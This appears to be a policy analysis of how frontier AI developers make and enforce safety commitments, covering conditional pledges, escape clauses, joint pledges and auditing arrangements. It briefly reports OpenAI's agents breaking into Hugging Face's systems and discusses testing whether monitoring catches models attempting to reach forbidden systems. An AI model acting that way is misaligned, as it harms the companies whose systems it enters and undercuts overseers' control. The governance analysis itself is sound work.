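The condition about overall risk may also be weaker than it looks. Once one dangerous system is on the market, a second adds less danger, because attackers can already use the first. Suppose one careless release raises the yearly chance of a disaster to 10%, and each later one adds half a percentage point. If five other developers follow, each can truthfully say that its own release adds little risk, but together they raise the chance to 12.5%.

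The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared, according to Fortune (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

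In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind states more generally that its measures protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection" (quoted by Anterola and colleagues). The statement includes no trigger and no procedure for deciding whether rivals have done enough. A developer could cite it to support a promise to adopt safeguards together or as an excuse for dropping them.

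### Anthropic's earlier pledge

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In the October 2024 version, it restated a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". If a model was about to become dangerous and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic was supposed to wait, whatever its rivals did.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes an exception that let Anthropic lower the required safeguards if another actor passed a capability threshold without them. Mengesha welcomes the openness of such a condition but calls it a "relaxation of commitments" because it reduces protection when danger has increased.

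Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the pledge. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI systems that can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a state-backed team couldn't use or steal the system to cause a catastrophe. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish its findings. It hopes to meet the recommendations, but no longer promises to do so alone.

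Anthropic's main reason for making its commitments depend on what rivals do is the collective-action dilemma. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

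*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, gives another reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. The difficulty was already visible two weeks before the change, when Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

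Supporters of the new version point out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. Critics reply that the old text read as an unconditional promise, and that Anthropic could have written plainly that the promise depended on rivals if it did. The critics have the stronger argument, because a company can lead people to rely on a promise even if it keeps the right to change it, and the purpose of an unconditional promise is to let others plan around it.

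### Three commitments about competitors

Anthropic replaced the old pledge with three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The wording below comes from version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Situation | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it then commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | No competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
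| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the case that worries people most, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic makes no specific commitment to delay in that case, although it says it would strongly consider a pause even in cases the table doesn't cover. In April, it clarified in version 3.1 of the policy that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this clarification does not commit it to pausing.

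The first commitment may rarely last long. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lead that allowed Anthropic to wait would soon disappear. The second commitment requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, including any Chinese developer close to building such a model. A single careless or secretive company would keep it from applying.

Both also depend on the definition of "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive price, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its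 latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Anthropic's definition of doubling in the policy is stricter than this. It concerns overall capabilities and compares progress with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. Anthropic decides whether a model meets the definition, so under the new policy it still has an incentive to avoid declaring that a threshold has been crossed.

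The second commitment comes closest to a threshold commitment, with a threshold of unanimity. But a threshold commitment takes effect once enough developers have made the same promise, whereas Anthropic's depends on what competitors can already demonstrate. Suppose all six developers in the earlier example had Anthropic's second commitment and no other reason to act. If none of them had strong safeguards, each would wait for evidence about the other five, and none would have to adopt them. A joint promise signed by all six would avoid this problem because no developer would have to act first.

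Anthropic must disclose more when it relies on competitors' behaviour to justify continuing. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and argues partly that its own models add little to it, it must publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. It must also explain how this affected its decision, what benefits it sees in going ahead, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

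Normally Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve these risk reports. If the comparison with competitors played a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review. These are real checks on management, and OpenAI's short clause has no obvious equivalent to the extra approval. But everyone who can approve the decision is part of Anthropic's own governance, and an outside reviewer can only comment on it.

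### When one departure releases the others

Escape clauses can turn one developer's departure into several. Suppose six developers follow a standard, and one abandons it for reasons of its own. The other five have clauses that release them after one, two, three, four and five departures respectively. The first departure releases the developer with the most lenient clause. If that developer also leaves, the second departure releases the next, and so on until nobody follows the standard. If the most lenient clause had required two departures, the first would have released nobody.

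OpenAI's wording requires only one departure, so if all five remaining developers had copied it, one rival's release could give them all grounds to relax at once.

Whether the remaining developers would relax the standard depends on which game they are in. In the coordination version, they do better by keeping it until a third has left. In the dilemma version, a developer always does better by leaving, and its public promise may be one of the few things that keep it from doing so. An escape clause releases it from that promise as soon as one rival has left.

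Mistakes can start the same process. If each of six compliant developers has a 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that a rival has dropped its safeguards, the chance that at least one makes this mistake in a given year is about 26%. If that developer then relaxes its own safeguards, the others can cite a real departure to justify relaxing theirs.

A promise to stay more protective than a rival limits the damage only slightly. Suppose the standard is thirty days of testing and one of six developers cuts its tests to ten. The other five can cut theirs to eleven and still be more protective. If the first then drops to five days to regain its advantage, the others can drop to six. The least careful developer ends up setting the pace, which Anthropic said it wanted to avoid. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might prevent this, but only if OpenAI counted the effect of other developers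 relaxing their standards as well as the effect of relaxing its own.

A clause could also be made harder to trigger by requiring two departures, or a finding by an outside body that a rival had dropped a safeguard. It could give the rival sixty days to restore the safeguard before anyone else relaxed, and require the others to return to the full standard once the rival did. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers file plans for what they would do if certain events occurred. In the example with six developers, such a registry would have shown everyone that a single departure could trigger one of the clauses, while there was still time to change it.

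### What executives have said

In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both spoke in favour of a pause that included every competitor. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wrote in June that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development and said it would help build the systems for a credible slowdown, but gave no further detail. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued in a report that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" should determine the rules.

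The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses Anthropic's June offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The same objection applies to any promise that depends on every rival.

In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused its training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). He did not say this depended on rivals, but "may have to" is not a commitment. That month Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* as a company, which went further than its executives' signatures, but the statement calls for tools rather than a slowdown.

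On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition depends on Anthropic's beliefs about safety, not on its rivals, so nobody outside the company could tell when it had been met.

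The essay also makes Amodei's position in January harder to interpret. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him to say outright whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties. If he would, the obstacle is coordination. If he thinks even a universal pause would sacrifice too much, he would not support one under any threshold commitment, although he might still support a slower pace.

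A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of their post, they suggested detecting when a model reaches a limit by using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. They left open where the first limit should be and how a developer would pass it.

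Altman and Brockman came closest to naming a way to check. None of these statements, as reported, lists the companies that would have to join or sets a date. In September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) had already asked developers to fill some of these gaps by immediately negotiating a joint framework for pacing AI that third parties could verify.

### Restraint that does not wait for rivals

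Anthropic has also announced two delays that do not depend on what rivals do. In his November essay, Amodei said the company would postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the state of the art before using it for research on making future models more capable. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it.

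It is hard to tell how much the company gave up. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay and would recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date or could confirm the new one. But the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and a false statement to them would have carried legal risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects to the size of the second step. If AI needed six more generations to reach extremely dangerous abilities once it started improving itself, as he supposes it might, six 14-day waiting periods would add only twelve weeks.

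Such small steps fit Anthropic's argument that a developer acting alone would lose too much by taking large ones. In Gan's model of three competing companies, one that restrains itself alone almost certainly loses the commercial prize, but it still makes a catastrophe less likely. Anthropic would answer that the three companies in the model are equally careful. If the most careful developer drops out, the others may build something more dangerous, and no leading developer is left to show that better safeguards are practical.

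That answer is reasonable, but it depends on whether a careful developer that stays in the race improves the industry enough to make up for speeding the race up. Amodei thinks the improvement is large. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says that rivals then become much more interested in those practices. But if setting an example works as well as he says, an unconditional promise should also attract imitators, and the case for giving one up is weaker than Anthropic suggested in February.

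The fear of losing the lead therefore justifies making a costly promise conditional, but not letting each company judge for itself whether the condition is met. A developer under commercial pressure will find it easy to doubt that every rival is careful, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date. Anthropic could use the framework to make an offer that rivals can accept, such as a promise to extend its waiting period from 14 days to 60 from 1 July if four of five named competitors sign the same promise by 1 May, with an outside auditor confirming that each has kept it.

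## Joint pledges by AI developers

The leading AI developers have made several joint safety pledges since 2023, but none of the five compared here was a threshold commitment. Each applied to a company as soon as it signed and stayed in force however few rivals joined.

Governments and summit hosts probably gave companies, in private, some of the assurance that a threshold commitment would provide. A company will usually ask who else is coming before it sends its chief executive to sign a pledge at the White House. Knowing this protects it from being the only one to sign, but not from a rival that signs and then doesn't change its practices.

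| Pledge | Signers among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI | Minimum number of signers | Date for action | How compliance shows | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | All but xAI | None | Immediately | Companies' own publications | Reputation |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | All five | None | Publish a policy by February 2025 | The published policy | Reputation |
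| EU code of practice, July 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; xAI in part | None | The dates in the EU's AI Act, from August 2025 | Mostly reports to the EU's AI Office | Possible fines under the Act |
| White House accord, September 2026 | All five | None | None at first; later 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Reports to each company's board | Reputation |
| Paris call, November 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | None | None | A public repository, once it exists | Reputation |

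### Scoring the 2023 commitments

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the first seven signers. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. xAI didn't join in any of these rounds. Its absence from the first means little, because Elon Musk had announced the company only days earlier.

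The companies made eight promises. They would have employees and outsiders test models before release, share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and use to run it). They would also encourage outsiders to report flaws, develop ways to label AI-made sound and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer. The promises took effect immediately and were to last until regulation covered much the same issues. Most set no numerical minimum, so a company could do very little outside testing and still claim to have kept its promise.

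*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight promises to score what each of the 16 companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. Protection of model weights was the weakest area, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, so the other five averaged about 54%.

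These scores measure disclosure, and actual conduct may be better or worse. A company that guards its model weights well but keeps the details secret to avoid helping thieves gets no credit for its security. Some low scores may not reflect a breach, because the commitments covered only models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023, and not every signer was training one.

The average score of 53% also doesn't show how much the pledge changed what companies did. OpenAI had already asked outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it signed the pledge. Measuring the pledge's effect would require scores from before July 2023, or scores for similar companies that didn't sign.

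### The deadline set in Seoul

Sixteen companies made more definite commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to The Logic, they agreed to assess their most advanced models for potential harms, set thresholds at which those harms become "intolerable", and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't reduce the risks. The signers included the five leading American developers and Zhipu AI of Beijing. They also promised to publish a safety policy on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

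Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve signers with published policies, or 60%. Some of the other eight may have published something on safety that METR didn't count.

The timing suggests that the deadline mattered. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies before the Seoul summit. Of the other nine companies, at least five (Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 of the United Arab Emirates) published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025. Those ten days were less than 4% of the time between the two summits, and companies working at their own pace would have been unlikely to publish so close together. The second summit gave them a widely known date and an audience that would notice if they came without a policy.

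However, a company could meet the deadline without being ready to follow a policy. On 10 February, xAI published a draft about future models that it was not yet developing. It promised a revised version within three months but took about six.

The policies also fell short of what the companies had promised in Seoul, since only eight of the twelve set conditions for halting development.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 showed how hard it can be to establish that a developer has broken a pledge. Google published a short safety document about the model about three weeks after it became available. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the first version experimental, so the dispute was partly about whether an experimental release counts as a release. Nobody was responsible for settling this, and the accusation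 brought Google some bad publicity.

### Signing one chapter of the EU code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is linked to the EU's AI Act, a law that imposes duties on companies offering general-purpose AI models in the EU. A company can use the code to show that it meets these duties. A company that refuses to sign still has the same duties and must demonstrate compliance another way, so it gains much less by staying out than an outsider does in the dilemma version of the six-developer example.

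The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

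Partial signing kept xAI in the chapter that matters most for catastrophic risks, and an all-or-nothing code might have lost it completely. But partial signing can also leave a chapter with too few adopters. Suppose a code has three chapters, each with the same payoffs as the coordination example, so a developer gains by adopting a chapter only if at least three others do. If six developers each drop one chapter and their refusals are spread evenly, every chapter keeps four adopters, which is enough for each of them to gain. If four of the six drop the same chapter, the two that remain each lose 1.5 by following it and have good reason to drop it too.

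The safety chapter is more exact than the other pledges, and it sets deadlines that an official can check. A developer must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market. If a model causes a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer must make an initial report within two days of learning of the model's involvement.

Signers also had time to prepare. The AI Office said that for the first year it would regard signers that hadn't yet implemented everything as acting in good faith, and the Commission couldn't fine them until August 2026. Outsiders can't easily score compliance as Wang and colleagues did for the 2023 commitments, because the most informative reports go to the AI Office and companies publish at most a summary.

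### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, did not sign.

The accord fits on one page. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which quotes most of it, each company promises four layers of control:

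- **Technical controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, so that they don't, for example, hack into other systems.
- **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problem.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** makes an independent assessment of the same controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

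The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord leaves open whether Congress or a federal agency should eventually make the four layers compulsory.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord includes no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, and does not specify what auditors must test. It also does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors to test for different things, and all report success.

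The accord originally had no dates, but officials and the companies added some when they met on 3 December. CNA reported that each company was to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies would also "aim to" have their board committees meet by 31 January to review compliance.

There was no deadline for the technical controls that the team, the auditor and the committee are supposed to oversee. The companies had to announce only "a roadmap and timeline" for these controls by 31 December, according to the White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

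The two dates work well as focal points because they are the same for all six companies and the White House announced them publicly. All six are among the twelve companies whose policies METR counted, which gives some reason to expect them to at least produce documents.

### What would show readiness

The deadlines are much clearer than what companies must do to meet them. A company that already pays an outside firm to test its models might meet the first deadline by calling that firm its auditor. The table separates what a company could merely announce from what would show that the arrangement works.

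| Due date | Promise | A declaration | Evidence of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Internal team | The company announces the team | The team can see training records, and has found a fault and got it fixed |
| 31 December 2026 | External auditor | The company names a firm | The firm has tested a model and can publish what it found |
| 31 December 2026 | Roadmap for technical controls | The roadmap itself | The controls catch violations that a tester has planted |
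| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards | The company announces that it has them | Outsiders can read them, and staff have applied them to a real model |
| 31 January 2027 | Board committee meets | The company gives the date of the meeting | The committee had an auditor's report and made a decision that the company carried out |

The order of the dates makes it unlikely that there will be strong evidence by the end of January that the controls work. If a company hires its auditor on 31 December, the auditor has 31 days to learn how the controls work before the board committee is due to meet. The company might not adopt its minimum standards until the last day, leaving the auditor nothing definite to check the controls against before then. A committee that meets on schedule can confirm that a team, a contract and a document exist, but it may have little evidence of whether the controls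 work.

An auditor could test the controls directly, as the ARPANET's operators tested their sites by switching off the old protocol. The auditor could have a model try to reach forbidden systems inside a sealed copy of the company's network, and count how many attempts the company's monitoring catches. If the monitoring catches 20 out of 20 attempts, its true catch rate could still be as low as 86%, because monitoring with that rate has about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row. Catching 100 out of 100 would rule out rates below about 97% with the same confidence.

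The planted attempts would also have to resemble what models actually do. After the Hugging Face break-in, a realistic test would include many agents working together as well as a single model making an obvious mistake.

The companies' minimum standards are internal, which raises a separate problem. Each company can write its own, and unless the companies publish them, nobody can tell whether all six have adopted the same standard. Publishing the standards would let the companies begin their regular meetings by comparing them, and they could then adopt the strictest version of each rule that all six can follow.

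The federal government could publicize missed deadlines. In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement on 4 October, they end on 1 February 2027, the day after the accord's second deadline. The accord doesn't require officials to list in the report what each company has done, but if they did, each company would know in advance that its rivals and customers would hear about a failure.

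### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty political leaders, company executives, researchers and others, in person and by video. The meeting ended with the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which ten companies signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. This list comes from the Canadian prime minister's office, as reported in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026).

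Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign the declaration, BetaKit reported. xAI is also missing from the list. The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed, according to the news agency dpa-AFX in *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan. Japan probably attended without signing, since it took part in the meeting but appears on neither of the other lists.

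Only two of the ten signatures came from the five leading American developers, so the total makes support look broader than it was. The other signatories included Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters. If the organisers had wanted a threshold, they would have needed a condition beyond the number of signatures, as in the Kyoto Protocol, such as signatures from four of five named developers.

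Signatory developers promised to disclose the known risks of their models, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and have a way to shut them down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in standard formats, collect them in a public repository, and strengthen early warnings about serious incidents, including any loss of control over an AI system.

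These promises create different incentives for the companies that stayed out. Google can read a public repository without contributing to it, so the repository gives Google little reason to sign. Early warnings could go only to signers, which would make membership more valuable as more companies joined. But a warning about an attack in progress may be most useful to a company outside the group, and withholding it could put the public at risk. Signers might do better to send urgent warnings to everyone and keep only the detailed follow-up analysis to themselves.

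A standard format would also help outsiders compare companies. At present, two developers can each report a reassuring result from a different test, and nobody can tell which model is safer. The repository could fix this if companies had to submit results from the same tests for every major release. If they can choose which results to submit, they may submit mostly flattering ones.

The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The call remains open to new signers, but companies have no deadline for joining. The signers could use a scheduled event as a deadline, as the Seoul signers did with the Paris summit. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to put AI high on the agenda. The signers could promise to open the repository by that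 year's summit, with results from every signer's latest model.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that such statements will never work without "teeth" and regulators to follow up, because they haven't worked before. The record after Seoul is better than he suggests, since at least five companies published policies just as a voluntary deadline arrived. His criticism applies more strongly to pledges that require companies to do more than publish a document.

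### When keeping a promise is expensive

Evidence that companies publish policies in response to a pledge gives little reason to expect that they would also hold back a finished model. Publishing a policy takes a few people some weeks and can help a company win customers, whereas a company that holds back a model can lose revenue and perhaps its lead.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's conduct since Seoul is not encouraging. Their commitments there made no exception for what rivals did, but both companies later made some of their own safeguards depend on what rivals did. Each company decides which risks count as intolerable, so each can argue that it hasn't yet built a model that poses them. But the changes fit badly with the Seoul commitments, and neither company needed the other signers' consent to make them.

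Both companies made sacrifices in 2026. OpenAI paused training after its own agents had attacked another company, and Anthropic postponed a training run, presenting the delay as its own decision. A joint pledge may have made these steps easier to defend to investors, but nobody has shown that either company would have acted differently without one.

Good evidence would have to come from a case in which a pledge required a company to do something costly, the company had a clear reason not to do it, and outsiders could see what it did. The accord's auditors might provide such a case. Suppose a week before a release, an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses one in five attempts by a model to enter a forbidden system. The accord requires the company to fix the problem, but not to delay the release until it has. The company could delay anyway and lose sales, or release on time and promise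 a fix. Customers and rivals could learn which it had done only if the auditor were free to publish the finding and its date.

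## What can replace automatic enforcement

AI developers that want to hold one another to a common standard have to combine several arrangements that are each weaker than automatic enforcement. No single one can detect, judge and punish a breach as a Bitcoin node does when it rejects an invalid block. An evaluator inside a company may notice a skipped test but can't stop the release, and a regulator with the power to stop it may not hear about the skipped test for months.

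### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like that of its own employees. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they are trained. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and he committed Anthropic to it without waiting for rivals. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and would publish their conclusions without Anthropic editing them. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reported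 that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would "do the same".

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started to receive this access. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Other evaluators get less access under a three-level system.

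| Level | What the evaluator can see | Who decides on publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic has to approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions that it can dispute in public | None named |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Much as at the second level | METR |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access afterwards. For now, Anthropic could block publication of an embarrassing finding by SecureBio, which it cannot do with METR.

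Two reports that METR published on 5 November show how much a company can still withhold. They came from an earlier review, separate from the new arrangement, in which METR studied internal data and interviewed staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

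McCandlish's reason is fair, and redactions need not matter much if the standard is simple. To check whether a developer gave its auditor thirty days with the final model, rivals need two dates and a confirmation, none of which would help anyone build a better model. Redactions do much more harm when compliance depends on judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't settle such a question without seeing the evidence. The review also appeared 113 days after 15 July, a long time in an industry where leads last a few months.

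More access won't necessarily remove these disagreements. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about verification before there is much to verify. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor can still compare a company's conduct with its written procedures, which Amodei calls checking "at the level of nuts and bolts", quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This check is more modest than certifying a model as safe, but it is what a common standard most needs.

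Evaluators also have to be willing to report what they find. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially, but CNA reports that experts are concerned about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers. An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported in 2013, suggests the concern is justified. Factories there normally hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. When the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors became about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories polluted less.

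Amodei's model for embedded evaluators is the bank supervisor who works alongside a bank's staff. The comparison leaves out the supervisor's legal power to order a bank to change what it does. METR has no such power, though it can publish its findings, while bank supervisors usually keep theirs confidential. Supervisors also sometimes fail to use their legal powers. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

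thezvi calls the promise of employee-like access excellent but thinks it has not entirely survived contact with reality, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. He also doubts that tests and audits have any "teeth" so far. Embedded evaluators do raise the chance that a breach comes to light, perhaps a great deal. The penalty has to come from someone else.

### An industry standards body

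OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a safety watchdog, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for independent auditors and define how voluntary safety commitments should work in practice, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which cites The Information. The planners disagree about whether it should also test models itself. Some think the government's Center for AI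 Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has too few resources to test them thoroughly.

A body like this could settle many of the questions that keep developers from adopting the same standard, such as whether an experimental release counts as a release and which firms may call themselves auditors. It could also collect and compare incident reports. But its strongest penalty would probably be expulsion, which would not stop a developer from selling its models.

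Expulsion from FINRA is far more serious because federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to it, so an expelled broker generally loses the right to do business. FINRA can also fine its members and bar individuals from the industry. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties, which gives those penalties legal force and keeps the industry from writing rules purely to suit itself. A voluntary body could fine its members only if they had agreed to it by contract, and a developer that disliked the terms could refuse to join.

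The companies at first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* still suggested that industry and government might soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA. But the partnership stalled, and the White House told the companies to reach a consensus within the industry before the government got involved, Asianet Newsable reports. By late September, the companies were planning to go ahead alone and launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

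Meta and xAI are not among the three founders, and a body that can't penalise outsiders gives them little reason to join. But without them there may be no consensus, and therefore no federal power to penalise anyone. Congress could solve this by requiring membership, as it did for brokers.

The body would also need conflict-of-interest rules. The planners considered Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, as a scientific adviser. If she took the post, she could be advising the organisation that decides who is qualified to do METR's work.

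### What governments can impose

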